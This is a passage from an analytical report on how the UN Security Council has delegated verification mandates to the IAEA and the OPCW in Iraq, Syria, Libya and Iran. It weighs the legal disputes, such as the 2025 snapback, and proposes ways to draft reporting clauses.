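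This was a good technical answer because the open questions would stay with people who could investigate them. But it offered little to Iraq, which wanted the embargo lifted. Dillon writes that talk of keeping sanctions as long as Saddam Hussein held power destroyed Iraq's willingness to cooperate. If he is right, more careful wording from the IAEA could not have resolved the dispute.

### How the task ended

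Inspections stopped on 16 December 1998, when American and British air strikes began. For the next four years, the IAEA's only work inside Iraq was an annual check of stored nuclear material under the ordinary safeguards agreement, according to an agency report reprinted by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The Council's mandate remained in force, although nobody could carry it out. In May 2002, the Council expanded it through resolution 1409, which had the agency review contracts for exports to Iraq. Baute found that the contracts helped explain Iraq's purchasing but were far from enough to show what was happening in the country.

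The inspectors returned in November 2002 under resolution 1441. In 1991 the Council had made requests of the Director General, but now it directed him to report any interference with inspections by Iraq and any failure to meet its disarmament obligations. The Council kept the final assessment for itself, but it now asked inspectors to identify breaches as well as describe their progress.

ElBaradei (2002) told the Council that December that Iraq had delivered a new nuclear declaration in seven volumes. The IAEA's preliminary conclusion was that the declaration's account of the old programme did not differ in substance from the one Iraq had given in 1998. Dillon thought inspectors could reach a credible conclusion about Iraq within a year if it cooperated actively, but they had less than four months. They had found no evidence of a revived programme when they withdrew in March 2003, before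 the American-led invasion.

The Council still did not end the task. The IAEA continued some investigations from outside Iraq, sent inspectors there for a week in June 2003, and went on reporting to the Council, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. A year later Baute wrote that the mandate was still in force and that inspectors were waiting for the Council to revisit it.

In June 2007 the Council ended the Iraq mandates of the IAEA and UNMOVIC in resolution 1762. Russia abstained, complaining that the Council was closing the matter without a clear answer from the inspectors. The IAEA's mandate had lasted more than sixteen years from the first request, and the inspectors had spent about half of that time barred from Iraq or waiting to return. In December 2010, resolution 1957 lifted the remaining 1991 restrictions on Iraq's weapons and civil nuclear activities.

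### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The invasion allowed an unusual check on the inspectors' work. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the occupied country for banned weapons. Its first leader was David Kay, the former Action Team inspector. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of the Special Commission, succeeded him and oversaw the group's main report in 2004.

The group concluded in that report that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to rebuild it had decayed afterwards. It found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the programme. These findings support Blix's 1997 findings on capability. After widespread looting and years without inspections, the group could not reconstruct exactly what Iraq had possessed in October 1997, but a large secret enrichment plant would have been hard to reconcile with the decline it found.

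Inspectors had missed some smaller items. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the centrifuge programme, had kept documents and sample components buried in his garden. The IAEA had warned the Council in 1998 that it could not rule out hidden centrifuge components or copies of weapon-related documents.

The group also judged that Saddam Hussein still hoped to regain a nuclear capability after sanctions ended, though it found no formal plan for doing so. Russia had been right that little of the programme was left to dismantle, but the United States and Britain had been right that Iraq had not disclosed everything, and that ending the programme did not prove Iraq had given up its nuclear ambitions.

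### Choices for a reporting clause

The agency's governing board should receive the report on the same day as the Council, an arrangement the Council later requested for Iran. Same-day reporting would have spared the IAEA Board its six-week wait in 1997, without giving the Board power to hold the report back.

The Director General should decide the final text of the report, and the resolution should require anyone forwarding it to leave it unchanged. The inspected state can publish a reply, as Iraq did. If the agency has to withhold evidence, it should say so and explain how it reached its finding.

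The agency can state what capability it has found, what the state has failed to disclose, and how each gap affects monitoring. The Council can then decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. The Council should not make progress depend on answers to "all" questions, because a trivial gap would then count as much as a missing weapon design.

Resolution 687 set no end date for the IAEA's work, so stopping it took a new resolution that any permanent member could veto. If a mandate ends automatically on a set date, one veto could block renewal and end inspections too early. A drafter could combine the two approaches by having investigation give way to monitoring when the agency reports that it has dealt with the known capability, unless the Council decides otherwise. Monitoring could then run for a fixed period long enough to detect an attempt to rebuild. The agency should also be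 able to hand the task back to the Council if the state keeps inspectors out for more than, say, a year, so that the agency does not remain responsible for assurances it cannot give.

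## Pairing a Council resolution with the agency's own decision on Syria's chemical weapons

In Iraq, the IAEA's Director General set up the Action Team three weeks before he explained it to the agency's governing board. For Syria, the OPCW's governing board, the Executive Council, adopted a plan for destroying the country's chemical weapons on 27 September 2013, and later that day the Security Council ordered Syria to follow it.

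### The two decisions of 27 September 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and on 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a framework for doing so. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day.

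The Convention would bind Syria only from 14 October, so Syria agreed to apply it provisionally until then. The Convention also gave the OPCW Executive Council unusual freedom in dealing with states that join after 2007. Such states must destroy their weapons as soon as possible, and the Executive Council sets the order of destruction and the procedures for verifying it. The plan (EC-M-33/DEC.1) therefore had a clear basis in the agency's own treaty.

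The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2118 (2013)* has the plan as an annex, so a reader can compare the two texts.

| Subject | OPCW Executive Council's decision | Security Council's resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Production and filling equipment destroyed by 1 November 2013; all weapons material eliminated by mid-2014 | No separate dates; Syria must comply with "all aspects" of the OPCW decision |
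| Access | Any site in Syria | Any site, and any person the OPCW has grounds to consider important |
| Who must cooperate | The Syrian government | The government and "all parties in Syria" |
| Moving weapons abroad | Not covered | UN members may acquire, transport and destroy weapons that the Director-General identifies |
| If Syria fails to comply | The OPCW Executive Council meets within 24 hours and considers telling the Security Council | The Security Council imposes measures under Chapter VII |
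| Reports | Monthly, to the OPCW Executive Council | Monthly, to the Security Council through the Secretary-General |

The OPCW Executive Council supplied the working instructions. It told inspectors to start by 1 October and to visit every site on Syria's list within 30 days, and it let the secretariat rehire inspectors whose terms had recently ended. Inspectors also had to visit any undeclared site named by a member of the Convention, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. In Iraq, the IAEA had depended on the Special Commission to choose undeclared sites.

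The Security Council supplied powers that the Convention could not, including authority over rebel groups. These groups had never joined the Convention, but some of them controlled territory that inspectors might need to cross. The Council also gave OPCW personnel legal immunities in Syria and let other countries remove the weapons.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, stressed after the vote that the Council had not acted under Chapter VII or allowed coercive measures, according to a summary on the website of the OPCW-UN Joint Mission. He was right that the resolution does not invoke Chapter VII as its basis. But the Council found a threat to the peace, cited Article 25, and used the word "decides" for Syria's main obligations. That was enough to bind Syria under the International Court of Justice's reasoning about Namibia. The threat of punishment was weaker, because the Council had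 promised Chapter VII measures without specifying any. It would need another resolution to impose them, and Russia could veto it.

The OPCW Executive Council had the legal right to refuse its consent, but it could hardly have done so in practice. Russia and the United States both had seats on the Council, and the main deadlines in its decision came from the framework the two countries had agreed on 13 days earlier. The decision still had legal value, because nobody could later argue that OPCW inspectors had gone to Syria on the instructions of an outside body. Members added that the decision did "not create any precedent for the future".

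### A complaint that the resolution broke the Convention

Bob Rigg, a former senior editor at the OPCW, argued in openDemocracy's *Syria's chemical weapons* that the Security Council was making the agency violate its own treaty. He thought only the conference of all member states could refer a grave case to the Security Council, and that resolution 2118 wrongly let the OPCW Executive Council do so alone. But Article VIII of the Convention gives the Executive Council that power too, and its members cited the clause in their decision.

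Rigg's other complaint, that moving the weapons abroad would breach the Convention, was stronger. Members of the Convention promise never to "transfer, directly or indirectly, chemical weapons to anyone", and the UN was asking Norway, Albania and Belgium to take Syria's. The Security Council's defenders can rely on Article 103 of the Charter, but that article gives priority to Charter obligations, and the Council had only authorised states to take the weapons. Many lawyers extend the article to authorisations, but this is disputable. In November 2013 the OPCW Executive Council adopted detailed requirements providing for removal, so the agency's members had at least approved what the Security Council had allowed.

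### The Joint Mission

Resolution 2118 left the UN's role open and gave Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, ten days to propose one. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 October 2013 from the Secretary-General*, he recommended a joint mission with the OPCW. Ban had worked out the division of responsibilities after consulting Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's Director-General, according to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2013). The Council authorised the mission by letter on 11 October, without another resolution. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Security Council Resolutions* lists further letters on the sea transport.

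Sigrid Kaag, a Dutch UN official, led the mission as Special Coordinator from 16 October. The OPCW handled verification, inspections and technical consultations. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that the UN dealt with the Syrian government and the rebel groups. Ban expected the mission to need about 100 people. Soon after it began, it had 26 OPCW experts and 50 UN staff, according to *Syria's CW declaration*, a post on The Trench, a blog specialising in chemical and biological weapons. The OPCW and the UN signed a supplementary arrangement on how they would cooperate.

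In Syria, one person led the mission, and the OPCW led on technical questions. This avoided some of the confusion in Iraq, where the Special Commission and the IAEA disagreed about which of them coordinated the nuclear work.

The mission oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Syrian forces drove them to the port of Latakia during the civil war, and Danish and Norwegian ships collected them there. The United States neutralised the most dangerous ones aboard a specially equipped ship, the Cape Ray, and plants in several countries destroyed most of the others. The last shipment left Syria on 23 June 2014, only a week before the deadline for eliminating everything, so the destruction finished late.

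The Joint Mission closed on 30 September 2014. In the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General* (2014), Ban thanked the mission's staff for eliminating Syria's "declared" chemical weapons programme. The mission's website omits "declared" and credits the mission with overseeing the elimination of the whole programme. The difference mattered because OPCW experts had already begun to find gaps in Syria's declaration.

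### The same method in Libya

Governments used the method again in 2016, despite the "no precedent" clause. Libya still had about 500 tonnes of chemicals from Muammar Gaddafi's weapons programme, and armed groups, including Islamic State, were fighting in the country. Libya asked for help destroying the chemicals abroad. The OPCW Executive Council adopted a decision on 20 July, and two days later the Security Council endorsed it in resolution 2298.

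The Council again authorised UN members to acquire, transport and destroy chemical weapons that the OPCW's Director-General identified, this time stating that it was acting under Chapter VII. A Danish ship took the chemicals out of Libya at the end of August, and Germany destroyed them. Libya was easier than Syria because the government had asked for the operation and inspectors already knew what was in the tanks. The Council mainly removed the legal obstacle to moving the chemicals.

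### Naming those responsible for attacks

Chemical attacks in Syria continued after the Joint Mission closed. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could establish whether an attack had involved chemical weapons, but not who had carried it out. In August 2015, Security Council resolution 2235 created the OPCW–United Nations Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible. The Council gave the Mechanism a one-year mandate and renewed it for another year in November 2016. The Mechanism blamed the Syrian armed forces for several attacks and Islamic State for others.

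Russia had voted for the mechanism but turned against it as the findings against Syria accumulated. In October and November 2017 it vetoed three drafts that would have extended the mandate. It complained about the investigators' methods, including their failure to visit Khan Shaykhun, where a sarin attack had killed dozens of people that April. The mechanism ended that November with several important cases still uninvestigated. Fernando Arias, who became the OPCW's Director-General the following year, tells this history in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). His audience included Russia, and he refers to the vetoes tactfully, saying only that members of the Council "faced disagreements".

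The mechanism had OPCW staff and used OPCW evidence, but its mandate came from the Council. When the Council stopped renewing that mandate, the agency's members had made no decision that allowed the work to continue.

Governments that wanted the investigations to go on therefore took the question to the OPCW. In spring 2018, a third of its members (65) asked for a special session of the members' conference. On 27 June the conference voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The vote exceeded the two-thirds majority the Convention requires, and no state had a veto. Arias then set up the Investigation and Identification Team.

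Russia objected that the conference had exceeded its powers under the Convention. It argued that the Convention set up a technical body to verify disarmament and establish facts, and that only the Security Council could assign responsibility for an attack. Members who wanted to change this, it said, had to amend the Convention. An amendment would have needed ratification, and Russia could have blocked it.

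Supporters of the decision replied that the Convention lets the conference act to promote the treaty's purpose, which includes ruling out any use of chemical weapons, and lets it delegate functions to the secretariat. They also noted that the rules for investigating alleged use already require inspectors to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. They added that identifying a perpetrator does not punish anyone, so the Council keeps its power over sanctions and force.

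Russia fairly replied that the clause about origins, which creates a duty to pass on what inspectors happen to learn, is narrower than a mandate to find the culprit. But it could cite no clause that reserves attribution to the Council. It had also accepted attribution work by OPCW experts from 2015 to 2017, when it could veto a renewal of their mandate. The supporters have the better legal argument, though they won the vote against the opposition of two dozen members in an organisation that prefers consensus.

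The conference also did less than critics feared. Arias explains that its instruction to identify perpetrators covers only Syria. The conference endorsed the principle of identifying them elsewhere, but giving the secretariat authority to investigate any member was "out of the question". For another country, the OPCW's governing bodies would have to decide case by case. The secretariat can also help a member that asks for support with its own investigation.

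In 2020 the team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and weapons involved and any chemical weapons it still had, and to correct its original declaration. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, reports that Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the members' conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. The Security Council imposed none of the Chapter VII measures it had promised in 2013.

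### After the fall of Assad

Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. The new authorities invited inspectors in, and the two 2013 decisions gave the inspectors a mandate they could use immediately. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its 152nd monthly report, affirms that both decisions still provide the legal framework and that a change of government does not cancel Syria's obligations. The Security Council and the OPCW's Executive Council still receive these monthly reports, including Arias (2025), *Progress in the elimination of the Syrian chemical weapons programme*.

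In the May 2026 report, the OPCW listed 19 of 26 questions about Syria's original declaration as still open. Syria had declared 26 locations, and inspectors suspected more than 100 others, of which they had visited over 20 since March 2025. They had also received dozens of boxes of documents. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, and the Syrian army was investigating. Inspectors left the country in March 2026 because of the security situation and returned after it improved.

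The OPCW Executive Council had tried to prepare for weapons too dangerous to store or move. Its 8 October decision, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), lets Syria destroy such weapons where it finds them. Syria must first consult the secretariat, declare the weapons and agree with the secretariat on plans for destruction and verification. The two do not need the Executive Council's approval in advance, but must notify it promptly. They must also preserve evidence of past attacks, to guard against the kind of loss that Kelley described in Iraq.

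Members of the OPCW Executive Council based the decision legally on the paragraph of resolution 2118 that authorises other countries to help. They also repeated the statement from 2013 that the decision sets no precedent, although that statement had not stopped them from building on the 2013 decision. Repeating it probably still makes consensus easier, because a government can accept an exception for Syria without agreeing that the same rules could apply to itself.

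In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story. Syria amended its declaration in June, and on 9 July the OPCW Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus.

That decision departed from the terms set in 2021. The members' conference had said it would restore Syria's rights once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all three measures, and in May the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none. But in November 2025 the conference had allowed the OPCW Executive Council to decide the matter based on Syria's progress. Members could reasonably treat a cooperative new government differently from the one they had punished. The change also shows that a treaty agency can revise its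 own sanctions much more easily than the Security Council can revise a resolution, since no single state can block the agency's decision.

In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The US representative told the Security Council on 3 September that the bombs were empty. The OPCW Executive Council had approved the verification plan in July, so Syria apparently did not use the October 2025 shortcut.

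Sabrina Dallafior, who had succeeded Arias as Director-General, visited Damascus that October and agreed with Syrian ministers to speed up the work. In early November inspectors found what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, a report by Syria's state news agency. On 23 November Syria's minister for emergencies announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta (2026), *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, from the same news agency. The next day Dallafior told the members' conference that she wanted the OPCW to handle Syria as a normal case.

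### What two decisions protect

An agency backed by a decision of its own governing board can answer challenges to its authority and keep working when the Security Council is divided. After 2017 the Council could not agree on who should investigate attacks in Syria, but OPCW members created a new team, suspended Syria's rights and later restored them. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which had only the Council's mandate, ended because of the dispute.

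Pairing the two decisions gave the OPCW no power to make Assad's government comply. Syria accepted inspections and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in 2013 and 2014, when Russia and the United States agreed on what they wanted, but it then kept other weapons hidden for a decade. Syria ignored deadlines set by the OPCW Executive Council, and Russia could protect it in the Security Council. A separate decision by the agency also gives little protection against pressure from governments that sit on both bodies, as the hurried adoption of the Russian and American timetable showed.

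The Security Council resolution has a technical flaw because it ordered Syria to comply with the OPCW decision "of 27 September 2013", which is a fixed text. If the OPCW Executive Council later relaxed one of the decision's requirements, Syria could still have to meet the original one under the resolution. A resolution can avoid this problem by requiring the state to comply with the governing board's decision and any later amendments to it.

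### The cost of reporting without an end date

Neither body set a date for the monthly reports to stop. This helped after Assad fell, because the OPCW already had a detailed list of what was missing. In 2026 inspectors found munitions that Syria had never declared, which showed that the agency had not invented its doubts. Soon afterwards, on 3 September, Russia's representative still told the Security Council that the OPCW's secretariat had spent more than ten years "politicising" the file and artificially prolonging it, according to the United Nations transcript.

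The reports nevertheless gave governments regular occasions to argue about the agency. In December 2023 Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, thanked Brazil and China for leaving the subject off the Council's programme during their presidencies (*Statement by First Deputy Permanent Representative Dmitry Polyanskiy at UNSC briefing*). That month the UAE Mission to the UN, which had no comparable stake in defending Assad, also urged the OPCW to keep to technical work and consensus, and called a recent decision by the members' conference "unprecedented". Even the September 2026 meeting, where the Council heard about the first destruction in twelve years, opened with a Russian complaint about the order of speakers.

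The same arrangement still applies under Syria's new government. It must send the OPCW its own monthly report, and in May 2026 the latest one had not arrived. In October 2025 the OPCW Executive Council renamed its standing agenda item to refer to "Assad-era" weapons, which distinguished the new government from the old one but left the reporting duty in place.

Ending the reports in 2014, when Syria's declared chemicals had left the country, would have been riskier than continuing them, because Assad could have claimed that the matter was settled. But monthly reports were more frequent than necessary in years when Syria gave inspectors almost nothing new. The Council could have started with monthly reports and moved to quarterly ones after the chemicals were removed, with an immediate report whenever inspectors found something important.

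Dallafior can persuade the OPCW's members to treat Syria as a normal case, but they cannot withdraw the Security Council's request for monthly reports. As with the Iraq mandate, that would take a new Council resolution.

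## Having the agency's board accept the task, and what happens when the mandate is disputed

The IAEA Board's backing for the agency has come under more strain over Iran than it did over Syria. Since autumn 2025, the Security Council's permanent members have disagreed about whether the Council's requests to the IAEA are still in force, and the Board has had to tell the Director General how to proceed.

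### From the Board to the Council in 2006

The Board acted first, under the agency's own Statute. It found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and reported Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006. The Arms Control Association says the Board reported Iran because it had failed to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council told Iran to halt certain nuclear work, and when Iran refused, the Council imposed sanctions in several stages.

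By 2010 the Council had adopted six resolutions on Iran. It ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, the reprocessing of used fuel to extract plutonium, and work on a heavy-water reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium. It also ordered Iran to give inspectors the access they needed to confirm the suspension. Iran's safeguards agreement allows all of this work, so the Council had given the IAEA's regular inspectors the extra job of checking whether Iran had stopped it.

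The Council also interfered with the agency's ordinary services. Resolution 1737 of December 2006 limited the technical help the IAEA could give Iran, and the Board followed with its own decision in 2007.

### How the Board accepted the 2015 task

Iran's partners in the nuclear deal of July 2015, which offered it relief from sanctions, were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The Council endorsed the deal on 20 July in resolution 2231 and again addressed its requests to the Director General, Amano. As the IAEA summarised them for the Board, he was to:

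- verify Iran's commitments for as long as they lasted
- update the Board regularly and, "as appropriate", the Council in parallel
- report to both at any time if he had reasonable grounds for concern about Iran's performance
- report to both when Iran had completed a list of first steps
- report to both once the agency could conclude that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use

Amano did not treat these requests as enough authority. He called a Board meeting for 25 August and asked the Board to authorise the work, subject to available funding and the agency's standard safeguards practices.

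Some of the work was new. In the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Amano explained that inspectors would visit uranium mines and mills and continuously watch the places where Iran made and stored centrifuges. These measures went beyond Iran's safeguards agreement and the additional protocol. The Council also wanted the agency to exchange information with the Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's parties. Iran would submit its enrichment plan to the agency as part of a declaration under the protocol, and Amano expected to share the plan's content with the Commission. The IAEA normally keeps such declarations confidential, so he had good reason to get its members' consent before sharing part of one with a small group of governments.

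The Board gave its authorisation on 25 August, before the new monitoring began. On 15 December, in resolution GOV/2015/72, published as the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), it agreed to end twelve of its own resolutions from 2003 to 2012, along with its limits on technical help. These would end when Amano reported that Iran had completed the first steps, and the same report would end the Council's six resolutions.

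In 1998, the Council had made progress on Iraq depend on answers to "all" of the agency's questions. This time, inspectors had to confirm that Iran had taken specific steps, such as putting centrifuges out of use. Amano delivered the report on 16 January 2016.

| | Iraq, 1991 | Iran, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the Council asked | The Director General | The Director General |
| When the Board acted | Three weeks after he set up the Action Team | Before the new monitoring began |
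| What the Board did | "Noted with appreciation" what he had done | Authorised the work, on conditions |
| Who received the reports | The Council, with later copies to the Board | The Board and the Council, in parallel |
| When the task would end | No date | After ten years, unless snapback came first |

The Council made its request in much the same way both times. The handling differed mainly because Amano chose to treat a request addressed to him as one that the Board had to approve. He had an easier job than Blix because Iran wanted the deal, and because the monitoring could not start until Iran had made its preparations, which left time for a Board meeting. A Director General who had to send inspectors to a hostile country within weeks might find it harder to wait for a vote.

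Resolution 2231 also asked for verification for "the full duration" of Iran's commitments, and Amano expected some of that work to last fifteen years, but the resolution was to end after ten. The Board had authorised the work for the full duration too, but "in light of" the resolution, so it is unclear whether the Board's authorisation would have been enough to support the last five years of inspections. The question never arose in that form, because the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year.

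### Two readings of how resolution 2231 ended

Under paragraph 8 of resolution 2231, all its provisions would end on 18 October 2025, and the Council would stop considering Iran's nuclear programme. Paragraphs 11 and 12 set out the snapback procedure. Any party to the deal could notify the Council that it believed another party was seriously breaching its commitments. The Council then had thirty days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the six earlier resolutions would apply again. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, since a permanent member could use it to end the relief but not to prevent the old resolutions from returning.

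Britain, France and Germany sent such a notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a draft to continue the relief got 4 votes, with 9 against and 2 abstentions, according to the UN's *10,001st Meeting*, so no veto was needed to defeat it. A week later the Council also rejected a draft to extend the relief, according to the UN's *Non-proliferation* (2025).

The three European governments hold that snapback took effect on 28 September. In a Council debate on 10 July 2026, transcribed in the UN's *Non-proliferation*, the British representative said that the six resolutions were back in force, that every UN member had to comply with them, and that resolution 2231 also remained in force. Paragraphs 9 and 12 of resolution 2231 support her last point, because under them a completed snapback cancels the resolution's expiry.

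Russia, China and Iran hold that snapback never happened and resolution 2231 therefore ended on 18 October as planned. Russia told the Council in the same debate that the agenda item no longer existed and that neither the Council nor the UN Secretariat had a mandate to discuss it. Iran's ambassador had argued in December that the resolution no longer had any "operative mandate", according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025). In another UN transcript, Iran makes the same argument about all reporting requirements under the resolution.

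Russia, China and Iran make two main objections to the European notification. The first is that Britain, France and Germany had lost the right to complain by failing to keep their own side of the deal. In 2023, for example, they kept sanctions that the deal had scheduled them to lift. The International Court of Justice supports the general principle in its Namibia opinion, reasoning that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them. The second objection is that the Europeans did not exhaust the deal's procedure for settling disputes, although the Europeans say they invoked it in 2020.

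Whether the resolution expired therefore depends on whether the notification of 28 August was valid, because only a valid notification would have stopped the expiry date from taking effect.

The Europeans have the better case on the wording. Paragraph 11 requires only that a party to the deal believes there has been significant non-performance. It does not require that party to have kept its own commitments, and the duty to exhaust the dispute procedure is in the deal itself, not in that paragraph. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, most Council members answered that it had left the deal and was no longer a party, but Britain, France and Germany never left. If other governments could first demand a judgement on the complaining party's conduct, they could also delay snapback indefinitely, which its drafters had tried to prevent. The objection about good faith is still serious,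 however, and no court has ruled on it.

Under the European reading, the Council would also be asking the Director General to verify compliance with two incompatible sets of rules. Snapback restores the order that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, but it does not cancel the Council's request to verify the deal, which allowed Iran to enrich uranium to a low level.

### The Board's instruction of November 2025

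The agency could not avoid the dispute by doing nothing. Rafael Grossi, Director General since 2019, would be acting on the European view if he went on to verify the suspension of enrichment, and on the Russian view if he stopped sending reports to the Council.

The Board made the decision for Grossi on 20 November 2025 in resolution GOV/2025/71, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the text of that resolution, notes that the six resolutions "shall apply from 28 September 2025" and that the Council's requests to the agency apply again with them. The Board asked Grossi to report every quarter on the safeguards agreement, to "implement and report on" the six resolutions, and to send the reports to the Council in parallel. Each report was to include details of Iran's uranium stockpile and centrifuges.

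"Noting" is a weaker verb than "deciding", and the Board has no power to settle what a Council resolution means. But in giving its instruction, the Board assumed that the Europeans were right. Over a third of the members that took part in the vote abstained.

The agency also needed the Board to act because snapback restored only the Council's resolutions. The Board had ended its own resolutions in 2015, and nothing in resolution 2231 could bring them back. The Board's new text did not cover everything in the old resolutions. For instance, it contained no specific decision on technical help to Iran, so on that subject Grossi had only the general instruction to "implement" the Council's resolutions.

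Much of the agency's work in Iran did not depend on the dispute at all.

| Matter | Legal basis | Does it depend on snapback? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's reports on nuclear material, and access to declared sites | Safeguards agreement | No |
| Early design information on new nuclear plants | Safeguards agreement; also the Council's resolutions | No |
| Suspension of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work | The Council's resolutions | Yes |
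| Iran's use of the additional protocol, which it signed in 2003 but never brought into force | The Council "called upon" Iran to apply it | Yes |
| The Director General's reports to the Council | The Council's requests; also the Board's November instruction | Only in part |

The Board's decision helped most with the last row. Even if the Council's requests had expired, the Board could still ask its own Director General to write a report and send a copy to the Council. But if the six resolutions are not in force, the Board cannot require Iran to suspend enrichment, which its safeguards agreement permits.

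Iran told Grossi the same day that the agreement they had reached in Cairo in September was terminated. It had set out procedures for resuming inspections after the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025. Iran's foreign minister had already dismissed it in October, after snapback. Inspectors kept some access. By late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the attacks, except a power plant at an early stage of construction, but they had still not seen any of the bombed facilities.

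### How the Director General words the disputed part

Grossi handled the dispute carefully in the opening pages of his first report under the new instruction, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February. He wrote that he was reporting "as requested by the Board" and put the Board's statement that the six resolutions applied in quotation marks. He also quoted Iran's reply that it considered any measures based on the "so-called 'snapback'" to be "null and void".

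He was less careful in the technical sections, where he wrote in his own voice that "Iran is required to suspend all enrichment-related activities" under Council and Board resolutions. That is true only if snapback took effect. He also described Iran's failure to apply the additional protocol as "contrary to" Council resolutions, although the Council had only called upon Iran to apply it.

The IAEA's next report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026), omitted most signs of a dispute. Grossi listed the six resolutions in a footnote and left out Iran's "null and void" reply. He still cited the Board's request as the reason for reporting, but someone who read only this report would not learn that anyone contested the resolutions.

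Grossi's findings were less open to dispute than his account of the law. He wrote that the agency could not verify whether Iran had suspended enrichment, which was correct whatever the legal position, and he did not say that Iran had violated the order to suspend it. By the agency's estimate, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began in June 2025. The agency aims to detect within one month any diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, but its inspectors had not seen this material for almost a year. Grossi could have been equally neutral about the law by writing that the Board considered Iran bound to suspend enrichment and that Iran denied this.

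### Reporting Iran under the agency's own Statute

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its inspections. It returned in early June, but only to the Bushehr power plant. On 10 June the Board adopted another resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026) mentions the Council's orders to Iran only in its preamble. The Board based its demands on the safeguards agreement, which both sides in the legal dispute accept is in force. It put off its report to the Council but said it was ready to decide the report's timing and content.

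The report would rest on a finding of non-compliance that the Board had made a year earlier, on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel first attacked. The Board made the finding because Iran had failed since 2019 to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places. The Arms Control Association mistakenly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites. The date matters to the argument about fairness, since Iran can blame the bombing for its later refusals but not for those earlier failures.

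The Board needed a further resolution to report this breach to the Council, as Murphy (2026) notes in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. It adopted one on 9 September by 23 votes to 3. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and 8 members abstained. The resolution again called on Iran to "urgently remedy its non-compliance" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

In their joint statement, Russia, China and Iran also argued that the referral "lacks a legal basis". Their argument is much weaker here than in the snapback dispute, because the Statute would require the Board to report breaches even if the Council had never adopted a resolution on Iran. Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, had the more practical complaint that the attacks had made safe access to the damaged facilities "materially impossible".

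Support on the Board had grown by four votes since November 2025, and abstentions had fallen by four. Some governments may have found it easier to support a text based on the safeguards agreement than one that accepted snapback. They may also have lost patience after more than a year without inspections at the bombed sites.

### The Council's votes on whether to meet

The dispute made it hard for the Council even to discuss the IAEA's reports. Russia and China objected to putting Iran's nuclear programme on the agenda, arguing that the Council had finished with it. According to the UN's *10168th Meeting (PM)*, the Council overruled them on 9 June 2026 by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. It did so again on 10 July, by the same margin. Procedural votes cannot be vetoed, so the two countries could delay these meetings but not prevent them.

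At the June meeting Liberia's representative complained that the Council had "allowed competing legal interpretations to displace collective responsibility". The disagreement also affected the committee of Council members that oversees sanctions on Iran. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that on 17 September Russia and China vetoed a draft to renew the panel of experts that assists the committee, days before the panel's mandate ran out. The draft had 11 votes.

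Russia had ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism on Syria in the same way. But neither country could veto the IAEA's quarterly reports, because the Board had asked for them.

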